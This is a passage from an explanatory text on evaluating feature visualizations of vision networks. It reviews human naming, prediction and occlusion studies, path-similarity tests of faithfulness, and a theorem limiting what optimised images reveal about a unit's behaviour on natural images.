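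Their comparison with ordinary pictures of faces is more striking.

| Image | Predicted activation |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image, greyscale | 0.339 |
| Optimised image, colour | 0.343 |

Anyone can recognise the photograph, yet the greyscale optimised image activates the unit about four times as strongly. The two optimised images activate it almost equally, but the colour version has fine texture and a pink and blue-green tint over the face. The comparison includes only one photograph and one drawing, so the exact ratio means little, and other photographs might activate the unit more strongly.

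This fits the lack of correlation that Nguyen and colleagues found in their generator's images. In the EnergyDPS study, too, images from EnergyDPS and MACO activated the features almost equally, but their average human scores differed by 0.86 points.

### Choosing images by eye

The TRIBE v2 paper recommends looking at several runs and selecting representative images by inspection. This produces clearer figures, but it lets the researcher's expectations influence the evidence. Someone who knows that a region responds to faces will tend to choose the image that looks most like a face, and that image then appears to confirm what they already believed.

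This effect grows with the number of runs to choose from. Suppose each run has a 20 per cent chance of producing something that could pass for a face, even though the unit has nothing to do with faces. The chance of getting at least one such image is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent with five runs and 89 per cent with ten. A reader who sees only the chosen image can't tell that the other runs looked different.

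The same paper's main figure includes all five images for each of seven brain regions, so readers can see how much the runs vary. But according to the caption, the researchers replaced one of the face images with the clearest face their method had ever produced. Their general conclusion doesn't depend on the replacement, since they report facial features in all five runs, but the figure makes a typical run look better than it is.

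Selection can also distort a comparison between methods. If researchers show the best of ten runs of their own method and only one run of a rival method, theirs will look better even if the two are equally good. They can avoid this by setting a rule in advance, such as always showing the first run, or by having someone who doesn't know the unit or the method choose the images. Showing every run is better still when there is room.

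Choosing units at random prevents researchers from reporting only the units that gave good images, but they can still choose the best of several images for each unit. Part 1 of VITAL's study used random classes, and the EnergyDPS study used random features.

### A diverse set or a single image?

None of these rating studies compares a diverse set with a single image for the same unit. In VITAL's naming task, participants described one image at a time. In the EnergyDPS study, every method had four images, so the scores can't show whether four are better than one. The residual replacement study used only real images.

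A fair comparison would need at least three groups of viewers. The first would see a single optimised image, the second four images from separate runs, and the third four images made with a diversity term. Without the second group, any benefit of the diverse set could come just from having more images.

Viewers should then name everything they think the unit responds to, because the display with the higher clarity score could be the less informative one. With the GoogLeNet channel for dog fur, for example, viewers might well rate the single image of a dog's head clearer than the diverse set, even though the set gives them a better idea of what activates the channel.

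## Prediction tests: do the images help people foresee a unit's response?

A viewer can recognise what an optimised image shows and still be wrong about what the unit responds to. If the image shows a baseball, the unit might respond to baseballs, to red stitching or to any curved stripes, and a clearer picture of the ball wouldn't settle which. Someone who understands the unit should be able to predict whether it will respond to a new photograph, such as one of a striped deckchair. A prediction test measures this ability by having people study explanatory images and then judge which of two new images activates the unit more.

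*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines the utility of an explanation as a difference between two probabilities:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The subtraction matters because people can often guess correctly without any explanation. An image that everyone recognises has zero utility if people predict the unit's response equally well without it.

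### One trial, step by step

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the test that later studies adapted. Their units were channel averages in GoogLeNet. A typical trial works like this:

1. Before the experiment, the researchers rank 50,000 ImageNet photographs by how strongly they activate the unit.
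2. The participant sees reference images on both sides of the screen. Nine of them activate the unit very strongly and nine activate it very weakly. All 18 are optimised images or all 18 are photographs.
3. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle. One comes from near the top of the ranking and the other from the very bottom.
4. The participant picks the query image that they think activates the unit strongly, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
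5. The screen shows the correct answer.

With two query images, random guessing gives 50 per cent. If someone knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2

An accuracy of 75 per cent therefore means knowing the answer only half the time.

The choice of query images determines how hard the test is. If a unit responds to dog fur, almost anyone can choose correctly between a poodle and a lorry, but a poodle and a fur hat would be much harder to tell apart. Borowski and colleagues chose extreme query images to measure how well people can do under the best conditions, so the accuracies they report are closer to an upper limit than to a typical value.

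### The claim about causes and correlates

The main argument for optimised images is that they separate causes from correlates. *Feature Visualization* illustrates this with channels whose optimised images suggest something different from the photographs that activate them most strongly. The captions read "Baseball—or stripes?", "Animal faces—or snouts?" and "Clouds—or fluffiness?"

If the argument is right, people who have seen optimised images should predict a unit's response better than people who have seen photographs, at least when the cause of the response appears without the things that usually accompany it, or the reverse.

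*Feature Visualization* also says that diverse images let researchers make predictions about a unit and check them against dataset examples, as with the dog fur channel. But the researchers made and checked these predictions themselves, for a few units, so the article doesn't show whether other people would make the same predictions.

### Photographs help more than optimised images

In their first experiment, Borowski and colleagues tested ten people who were familiar with convnets. They used 45 channels from nine layers, choosing 36 at random and nine because their images looked easy to interpret. They made the optimised images with the method in *Feature Visualization* and intended the photographs only as a simple baseline.

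Participants chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with optimised images and in 92 per cent with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. By the formula above, 82 per cent corresponds to knowing the answer in 64 per cent of trials, and 92 per cent to knowing it in 84 per cent. With photographs, participants were also more confident in their correct answers and gave them 3.7 seconds faster on average.

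The optimised images were useful, but less so than the baseline. Choosing channels with appealing images made little difference, which suggests that the examples in publications are not much more informative than randomly chosen ones.

The second experiment compared 10 experts with 13 lay people, using 80 channels. The experts did not do significantly better, and both groups did better with photographs than with optimised images. A modest difference between such small groups could go undetected, but years of work with neural networks evidently don't make optimised images easy to use.

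One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. This is a fair reply if the aim is to predict responses to photographs, but optimised images may still show accurately what the unit responds to, in a form that people find hard to apply to photographs.

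The optimised images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. The researchers tried stopping the search early, when the activations matched those from the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful.

### One reference image or nine

The second experiment is relevant to diversity because it also varied the number of reference images. Whenever a display had several optimised images, Borowski and colleagues added a diversity term to the search. The table compares the displays with the fewest and the most images.

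| Reference images | Accuracy, optimised | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One that activates the unit strongly | 64% | 73% |
| Nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly | 72% | 91% |

Showing several images instead of one added 8 percentage points with optimised images and 18 with photographs. A set of optimised images, generated with a diversity term to make them differ, was therefore somewhat better than one optimised image but no better than one photograph.

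Diversity may not account for all of the 8 points. The larger display also includes images that activate the unit weakly, and several participants said these were important to their decisions. Borowski and colleagues also tested the two changes separately and found that both tended to help, though not every difference was significant. They didn't test a display of nine optimised images from separate runs, so the experiment can't show what the diversity term itself contributed.

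Participants who saw the large display of optimised images scored 82 per cent in the first experiment and 72 per cent in the second. The second experiment used a different sample of channels and included lay people, but lay people did about as well as experts, so the channels are the more likely reason for the drop. Since scores can differ this much even with the same method, comparing them across studies is unreliable.

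Variety may also confuse people. For one channel in the first experiment, nine of the ten participants answered correctly with photographs, but only four did with optimised images. Borowski and colleagues thought the optimised images were too different from one another to suggest a common concept. For another channel, the photographs clearly showed that the direction of stripes mattered, but the lines in the optimised images seemed to run in random directions. The researchers suspected that the diversity term was partly responsible, along with settings they had not tuned for each layer.

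These are impressions based on ten answers per channel. On another channel the result was reversed, with nine correct answers from optimised images and four from photographs, and this time the photographs varied too much. But the striped channel shows that the diversity term can hide the one property a viewer needs to know, if the unit needs horizontal stripes and the term produces slanted ones.

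### Covering part of a photograph

Borowski and colleagues' test can't settle the claim about causes, because participants can answer correctly by relying on correlates. Suppose a unit responds to stripes and all nine reference photographs show baseballs. A participant who concludes that the unit responds to baseballs will still choose correctly if the strong query image is another baseball.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore gave participants a different task. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a square in each, with sides 40 per cent as long as the photograph's. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more,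 which requires some idea of which part of the photograph matters.

The team tested 18 GoogLeNet channels online, with 50 participants in each of five groups. Four groups saw nine reference images that activate the unit strongly:

- optimised images, made with a diversity term
- photographs
- a mixture of five photographs and four optimised images
- photographs with everything blurred except the patch that matters most to the unit

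The fifth group saw no reference images.

Participants who saw optimised images were right in 67 per cent of trials, only 7 points more than the 60 per cent for those without reference images. The other three kinds of reference image gave 66 to 67 per cent, so optimised images showed no sign of the advantage over photographs that the claim about causes implies. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants.

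People score above chance without reference images (60 per cent) because they can guess sensibly. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible would score 63 per cent, and so would always choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area, such as blue sky. Neither rule uses any information about the unit, yet each is nearly as accurate as people who have studied nine images of what it responds to.

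The result is partly good for optimised images, because photographs lost their lead over them. The same researchers had repeated the original test online, with 130 people per group, and found 84 per cent accuracy with photographs and 65 per cent with optimised images. The 19-point lead disappeared when people were asked which part of a photograph matters. Much of that lead perhaps came from overall resemblance between the reference and query photographs, which doesn't help people choose between two copies of one photograph.

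Another explanation is that the covering test is too insensitive to reveal differences. The blurred photographs show which patch matters most, yet they helped no more than the others. A square of fixed size may cover only part of what drives the unit, and the squares in the two copies can overlap. Accuracy did tend to rise when the two copies differed more in activation. The study is good evidence against a large advantage for optimised images, but it can't rule out a small one.

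### More networks, and query images below the top

Researchers developed the usual settings for optimised images largely on GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the original kind of test on nine networks, including newer and larger ones. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of these responses passed their quality checks.

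Accuracy was about 80 per cent for every network when the references were photographs. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly below GoogLeNet, so neither a larger network nor more training data made individual units easier to understand.

Optimised images were less helpful than photographs for all seven convnets. The researchers made no optimised images for the two vision transformers because they thought no existing method was well enough established, and found one step of Ghiasi and colleagues' procedure hard to justify. Optimised images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples were much more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped far more.

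The most damaging result came when the researchers made the query images slightly less extreme. For two networks, ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method, they sampled photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of using the most extreme ones. Only 500 of the 50,000 photographs lie above this point, so the strong query image still activated the unit more than nearly all others. Yet accuracy fell close to chance with optimised images, and it also dropped sharply, though not as far, with photographs.

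The researchers also used a diversity term to generate the reference sets in this study, and adjusted its strength for each network. This diversity evidently didn't prepare people for images that activate a unit slightly less than the top ones. But the study didn't test people with only one reference image, which might have helped even less.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair. If the strongest photographs formed a separate peak in the distribution of activations, the references might show one kind of response and the query images another. They found a single smooth distribution and concluded that both sets show the same kind. This is only weak evidence, because a unit could respond very strongly to cat faces and a little less strongly to car bodies, and the two ranges can overlap to produce one smooth tail. References taken from the top would then show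 only cats, and people would have to guess how the unit responds to a query image of a car.

Tests like this are also expensive. The researchers estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In 2024 Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participants with a calculation of how similar two images look. According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the automated scores correlate with human results, and most of the differences between networks come from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret. The calculation can cover every unit in a network, but because it relies on visual similarity, it probably can't distinguish a unit for baseballs from a unit for their stitching when the two always appear together.

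### Choosing query images from the whole range

Extreme query images also fail to catch explanations that are too broad. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about verbal explanations. Most studies have asked people whether a description fits the images that activate a neuron most. This measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that the description covers. It doesn't measure whether other images that fit the description also activate the neuron.

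Suppose a unit is active only for lemons, and that out of 1,000 photographs, 100 show fruit and 20 of those show lemons. The description "fruit" fits all 20 photographs that activate the unit, so its recall is perfect, but it also fits 80 that don't. In a prediction test, someone who believes that the unit responds to fruit will always choose correctly when the query images are a lemon and a lorry, but will have to guess when they are a lemon and a banana.

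Oikarinen and colleagues use the correlation, across all images, between the unit's activation and the presence of the described thing. In this example, "lemon" has a perfect correlation of 1, and "fruit" only 0.43.

The difficulty is that people would have to label many images. Labelling every image in a dataset would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron, but a small random sample often contains nothing relevant. A random 20 of the 1,000 photographs would include no lemon about two thirds of the time.

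The solution is importance sampling. An AI model first estimates which images contain the described thing, and the procedure then draws images more often if they contribute more to the estimated correlation. To correct for this, the procedure gives an image that is ten times as likely to be drawn a tenth of the weight. The method reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels. The raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time, and a statistical correction for their mistakes reduced the number of ratings needed by roughly another factor of five.

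The study didn't test optimised images, but its criticism applies to the prediction tests above. If both query images come from the extremes of the unit's activation, references that show only the strongest facet can work as well as references that show every facet. A fair test of diverse images needs query images from weaker facets, and others that resemble the references but don't activate the unit.

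### Choosing by elimination

A participant can also answer correctly by working out what the unit doesn't respond to. If all the weakly activating references show maize, and one of the query images does too, the other query image is the obvious choice.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a study from May 2026, measured how much this matters by replacing the strongly activating references in trials from the 2023 study with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which convey little or nothing about the unit. The weakly activating references stayed. Participants should have performed at chance if they relied only on the strong images, but they were right in 60.0 per cent of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

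Comparing each network with its own baseline reverses their order. ResNet-50 scored higher in the original test, with 83 per cent against the vision transformer's 80, but its score is 23 points above its baseline, while the vision transformer's is about 26 points above.

The researchers treat the baseline as an artefact, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn what the strong images convey. But knowing what leaves a unit inactive is also knowledge about it. Elimination doesn't account for Borowski and colleagues' finding, because photographs beat optimised images by 9 points even when participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weak ones.

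### Pointing and describing

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* uses two other tasks instead of the choice between two images. The units are sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers: two classifiers trained on labels (ViT-S and the larger ViT-B), two models trained on images alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3), and two trained on images paired with text (CLIP and SigLIP). The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

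Each trial showed one optimised image made with MACO together with nine photographs that strongly activate the feature and a heatmap for each photograph marking where the feature is active.

In the localizability task, the participant also sees a new photograph and clicks where they expect the feature to be active. To score the click, the researchers find the share p of the new photograph's heatmap that lies below the value at that point. They do the same for the heatmap's average value, which gives p_μ. The score is

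s = 0.5 p/p_μ if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise

If the average value is higher than 60 per cent of the values in the heatmap, then p_μ = 0.6. In that case, a click at p = 0.9 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.875, and a click at p = 0.3 scores 0.25.

The paper describes 0.5 as the chance level, but random clicks don't always average 0.5. A random click is equally likely to have any value of p, so its expected score is 0.75 − 0.5 p_μ. This is 0.5 when p_μ = 0.5, but only 0.35 when p_μ = 0.8, as can happen when a feature is active in one small area. A person who clicks at random is therefore expected to score lower on concentrated features, so this flaw can't explain why those features scored higher in the study.

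In the semanticity task, the participant describes the feature in words and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers use CLIP to score a description's plausibility by how similar it is to the most active parts of the nine photographs. They also measure agreement, the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives the median scores, with localizability multiplied by 100.

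| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The plausibility scores look close together because their range is narrow. Descriptions of unrelated features score 0.19 on average, and the highest scores are around 0.35.

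People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they did worst on those features in the localizability task and agreed least about what the features were. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that only measure how clear an image seems to people.

Localizability tests prediction, since the participant must apply what they learned to a new photograph. Semanticity is closer to a test of naming, because the score depends on photographs the participant has already seen. A description such as "fruit" for a lemon feature could score well on both plausibility and agreement.

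Neither task shows how much the MACO image contributed, because every participant also had nine photographs and their heatmaps. A second group without the MACO image would provide the comparison that the definition of utility requires.

### Why newer methods get better results

Two studies by the developers of newer methods are more encouraging. In a prediction test by Fel and colleagues, people did better with images from MACO than with images from the Fourier method. In a questionnaire by Görgün and colleagues, volunteers preferred VITAL's images to those from other methods.

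These results are compatible with the less favourable ones because the comparisons differ. Borowski and colleagues compared optimised images with photographs, whereas MACO's advantage is over another kind of optimised image. If people scored 65 per cent with Fourier images, 75 per cent with a new method and 84 per cent with photographs, the new method would be a clear improvement, but photographs would still be the better choice for anyone who has a dataset. The Fourier method is also a weak baseline on the large networks for which Fel and colleagues designed MACO.

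In VITAL's questionnaire, participants scored the options in front of them but were not tested on new photographs to see whether they had understood the unit. Görgün and colleagues say that they aim to make images more understandable and that the field still lacks agreed measures. Their questionnaire suits that aim, but a participant could give a high score and still be wrong about what drives the unit.

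VITAL's images for inner neurons might well do better in the original prediction test than earlier optimised images, because they resemble the patches that activate a neuron most. The covering test would be more informative. If VITAL's relevance weighting leaves out things like the grass behind a bird's beak, people shown its images should be better than people shown the original patches at predicting whether covering the beak or the grass lowers the neuron's activation.

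## Faithfulness: what an optimised image proves about a unit

Faithfulness is how closely optimised images reflect what drives a unit on natural images. It differs from recognisability, because a unit that has nothing to do with dogs may respond to a clear picture of a dog's head. Prediction tests don't measure faithfulness directly, because people can make poor use of an accurate picture. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence inside the network.

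### From the image to the unit

Someone who sees a dog's head in an optimised image and concludes that the unit detects dog heads in natural images is relying on three premises:

1. The image strongly activates the unit.
2. People see a dog's head in the image.
3. The unit responds to natural images for the same reasons that it responds to this image.

One run through the network shows how strongly an optimised image activates a unit, and naming and rating studies test what people see in the image. It is much harder to check whether the unit responds to the same features in natural images, because gradient ascent can raise the activation in ways that photographs never do.

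The conclusion can be false even when all three premises are true. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. If the optimised image shows a realistic cow on grass, it activates the unit, people see a cow, and grass drives the unit just as it does in photographs, but the unit doesn't detect cows. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that the thing people see is what activates the unit.

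### Comparing paths through the network

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether GoogLeNet (also known as Inception-V1) processes optimised images the same way it processes photographs. Photographs of cats share features such as paws, so they should activate some of the same neurons in the layers before the "cat" score. A faithful optimised image of a cat should activate those neurons too.

The researchers used class units because we know what these should respond to. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random, made ten optimised images for each with the method in *Feature Visualization*, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. They compared pairs of images at each of the network's 138 layers and sub-layers.

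They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their sizes. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and two photographs of cats produce the activations (9, 4, 1, 0) and (7, 5, 2, 1). The order is the same, so the correlation is 1. An optimised image that produces (2, 8, 0, 5) has a correlation of 0 with both photographs.

Even unrelated photographs have something in common, so the raw correlation means little without a baseline. Write s_same for the average correlation between photographs of the same class, s_diff for photographs of different classes, and s_opt for an optimised image and photographs of its class. The normalised score is

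S = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

If s_same is 0.40, s_diff is 0.20 and s_opt is 0.22, the score is 0.1. A score of 1 means the optimised image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does.

The score stayed close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza was. The score rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same results.

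The rise near the end is weak evidence of a shared path, because any image with a high "cat" score must produce suitable activations in the layers just before that score. Low scores in the earliest layers are not very damaging, since an optimised image can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. The low scores in the middle layers matter most, because an image that explains how the network recognises cats should activate the same cat-part features as photographs do in those layers.

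Any unfamiliar picture might score as low as an optimised image, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for classifiers, and NINCO has none of ImageNet's classes. In both collections, the network processed photographs of the same class much more similarly than it processed optimised images and ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar content alone therefore doesn't explain the result. Optimised images may still be far more unfamiliar than anything in NINCO, which contains only photographs. That would explain their low scores, but it wouldn't make them more faithful.

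One weakness of the test is that it compares every activation in a layer, position by position, including neurons that hardly affect the class unit. An optimised image that repeats a cat's face across the picture could score badly because it lacks background objects such as a sofa and puts the faces in unusual places. Comparing only the neurons that contribute to the "cat" score would be fairer. The normalised score is also unstable where s_same and s_diff are close. If they differ by 0.02, a change of 0.01 in s_opt moves the score by 0.5. The researchers dropped layers where the difference was below 0.01 and smoothed the rest.

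The experiment covers one network, one method and ten class units. It gives good reason not to assume the premise about natural images, but it can't show how images from newer methods or for inner units would score.

### What the theorem rules out

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could infer from optimised images in principle. In their theorem, a unit is a function f that maps every image to an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values, and has to predict f(x) for any other image x.

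A viewer who ignores the images can always guess the midpoint of the two activations and never be wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no method of reading the images is guaranteed to do better if the viewer knows nothing else about the network. For every unit and every such method, some possible unit has the same two extreme images but makes the method wrong by at least half the range.

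A one-pixel image is enough to show why. The table gives the activations of two units as the pixel goes from black (0) to white (1).

| Brightness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For both units, a search can return black as the weakest image and white as the strongest. But mid-grey leaves unit A inactive and fully activates unit B, so any single guess at the response to mid-grey is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The viewer can't tell from these two images whether a unit's response to mid-grey is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

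The result still holds if the viewer knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that the network is the best possible fit to some unknown data. Knowing more about the unit may help a little. For convex functions, whose graphs never rise above a straight line between two of their points, the researchers prove only that every method of reading the images is wrong by at least a quarter of the range for some unit. A method might therefore do better than guessing the midpoint of the range, but they don't show that one exists. If the viewer knows that the activation can change only slowly as the image changes, the two extreme images may reveal which extreme a new image's activation is closer to. The viewer can predict every unit's activation exactly only in trivial cases, such as a linear function of one pixel.

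Two different units can have the same optimised images, even when the images have only two pixels. With pixel values between −1 and 1, the unit 3x₁ − 4x₂ from the earlier example has its highest activation, 7, at (1, −1) and its lowest, −7, at (−1, 1). So does the unit 4x₁ − 3x₂, yet the image (1, 1) gives −1 for the first unit and 1 for the second. Geirhos and colleagues note that a different constraint can help with linear units. If the image's length is fixed at 1, the optimised image is (0.6, −0.8) for the first unit and (0.8, −0.6) for the second, so the images distinguish the units. A constraint can therefore make an image more informative as well as easier to recognise.

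The theorem proves that misleading units are possible, but not that training produces many of them. People's above-chance scores in prediction tests don't contradict it, because the way people interpret the images may work for the units that training on photographs usually produces. Geirhos and colleagues regard this as an open question.

They also looked for evidence that simpler units are easier to understand, as the theorem suggests. For 84 GoogLeNet units, they measured how much the gradient's direction changed during activation maximisation and compared this with people's scores in an earlier prediction test. People scored higher on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first few steps (a correlation of −0.36). This is only weak evidence, because the correlation weakened over the full 512 steps and a second measure of simplicity showed no relation to the scores (0.02).

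A network's maker can deliberately make its optimised images misleading while the network classifies photographs almost exactly as before. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this mainly to prove that a network's behaviour on optimised images can differ from its behaviour on photographs. It also means an auditor shouldn't rely on optimised images to inspect a network from someone they don't trust. Adding dataset examples doesn't fully solve the problem, because a maker can also manipulate which photographs activate a unit most.

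### Checking the reading against photographs

The simplest reply is to test the conclusion on natural images. If someone thinks a unit detects dog heads, they can run photographs with and without dog heads through the network and compare the unit's activations. This makes the premise about natural images unnecessary, because the evidence comes from photographs.

Looking only at the strongest dataset examples is a weaker check. Photographs pass the path comparison by definition, but they may all contain the same irrelevant thing, like the grass around the cows. Two units can also share their ten strongest photographs and respond very differently to others, so Geirhos and colleagues argue that their theorem extends to dataset examples. A random sample from the whole range of activations is more useful because it supports statistical conclusions about other photographs from the same source.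 It still doesn't show whether the unit responds to the cow or the grass unless some photographs contain one without the other, or the researcher covers part of the picture.

### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* offers a more direct answer to the path comparison. As described earlier, its search starts from a photograph x₀ and penalises moving away from it. With τ for a random transformation and h for the activations in an early layer, it maximises

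a(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

Each step applies the same transformation to both pictures, so the penalty measures real changes and not, for example, a shift to the left.

The paper tested this on GoogLeNet with 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, changing each one to raise the score of its own class. It then compared each changed image with photographs of the same class, excluding the one it started from. On average, the changed images, which the paper calls "super-natural", resembled the photographs more closely than the photographs resembled one another.

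Optimised images may score higher than real photographs only because they are unusually typical, not because they are more faithful. Suppose each photograph's activations combine a pattern shared by the class with details of its own, and that both contribute equally to the variance. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, but an image with only the shared pattern has a correlation of 0.71 with each photograph.

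The high similarity is also partly due to starting each search from a photograph of the right class. But the starting point can't account for all of it, because with λ = 0 the same searches drifted towards the paths of ordinary optimised images. With a very large λ, the images stayed close to photographs in the early layers but less so in later ones. Moderate values worked best. The experiment supports the premise about natural images for class units and for pictures close to a photograph, but it didn't include a path comparison for inner units.

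The method is less convincing as evidence of what activated the unit in the original photograph. In the paper, raising the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph changed the picture a great deal, although that score was initially among the lowest for the photograph. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had found something like a school bus in the iguana. Conversely, a photograph that already activates the unit as strongly as possible would hardly change, even if it is full of what the unit responds to.

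The paper therefore adds a mask that hides changes in areas that mattered little to the unit in the original photograph. It sets the mask's threshold by comparing many photographs, so that a picture with nothing relevant in it can be hidden completely. The mask supports the premise that what remains visible is what activates the unit, provided the heatmap it is based on is accurate.

A test with nearly 300 people gave modest support for *Feature Accentuation*. For each of 50 inner units, the researchers chose a crop of a photograph that strongly activates the unit. The network represents this crop very differently from the dataset example that activates the unit most. Participants had to choose which of two similar crops activates the unit. They were right in 58.4 per cent of trials with the method's images, 55.9 per cent with the strongest dataset example and 50.3 per cent with no explanation.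 The paper reports a significant advantage for its method (p = 0.021), although the standard errors in its table are about 5 points each, larger than the 2.5-point gap between the two kinds of explanation. If participants guessed whenever they did not know the answer, a score of 58.4 per cent means they knew it in only about one trial in six.

The paper acknowledges that the penalty, like MACO's fixed magnitudes, can also keep an image from showing a misleading cue that the network relies on.

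### Weighting by relevance

Görgün and colleagues use relevance scores to exclude content that doesn't affect an inner unit, such as the grass behind a beak, from VITAL's images. This mainly supports the premise that what people see in them is what activates the unit.

Relevance weighting does less to support the premise about natural images. The scores describe how the unit responds to real patches, but the finished picture is new, and the network may process it differently. Matching the activations of photographs in several layers should reduce this risk. It doesn't guarantee a good score in the path comparison, though, because that comparison depends on where activations occur, which VITAL's loss ignores. Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a new method run the comparison on its images.

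### What a diverse set can refute

A diverse set of images is most useful for rejecting an interpretation that is too narrow. For the dog-fur channel in *Feature Visualization*, the single image suggested that the channel responds to the top of a dog's head. The images without eyes in the diverse set count against that interpretation, provided they activate the channel strongly.

One optimised image of eyeless fur that activates the channel is enough to refute the claim that the channel responds only to dog heads across all possible images, however the network processes it. It doesn't refute the same claim about photographs, because the channel might respond to the fur by a route that no photograph uses. The spoon among the dataset examples does refute that claim, because it is in a real photograph and has no head. The set of optimised images gave the researchers a reason to suspect that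 texture mattered, and the photographs confirmed it.

| Claim about the channel | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| It needs eyes in every image | An optimised image without eyes that activates it strongly |
| In photographs, it needs a dog's head | A photograph without a dog's head that activates it strongly |
| In photographs, it responds to all fur | A photograph of fur that leaves it inactive |
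| It has no facet besides furry texture | Any image of another kind that activates it strongly |

This fits the advice of Geirhos and colleagues to use optimised images for exploring ideas about a network, not confirming them. The set also suggested a reading that was still too narrow, since the channel responds to a spoon, which has no fur. "Texture and colour like dog fur" is closer, but the strongest dataset examples can't show how often fur in other photographs fails to activate the channel.

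### What a diverse set cannot prove

A set of optimised images can't establish that the unit responds to natural images for the same reasons. All the images come from the same kind of search and may activate the unit through the same unnatural path, so ten images that all show fur are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The low scores in the path comparison came from ten optimised images per class, so a single unlucky run is unlikely to explain them.

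Testing each image in a set separately would be more informative, as long as the researcher compares it with the right photographs. An accurate image of a stuffed pepper might score poorly against bell pepper photographs in general, because most of them show whole peppers, so the researcher would need to compare it with photographs of stuffed peppers.

A set of optimised images also cannot prove that it includes every facet. If a facet appears in 10 per cent of separate runs, six runs will miss it with probability 0.9⁶ = 53 per cent, and it takes 29 runs to bring this below 5 per cent. A diversity term may find the facet sooner, but neither it nor more runs will help if the image prior excludes such images or their activation is below the threshold.

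To find such gaps, a researcher can collect photographs that activate the unit clearly, though not necessarily very strongly, and look for any that resemble none of the optimised images. Even one such photograph proves that the set of optimised images is incomplete, while finding none is reassuring only about the kinds of image in the collection. The search should include moderate activations because the strongest photographs can miss something the unit responds to. Ju and colleagues, for example, found that a ResNet-18 neuron responded to spiders, which were missing from its strongest photographs.
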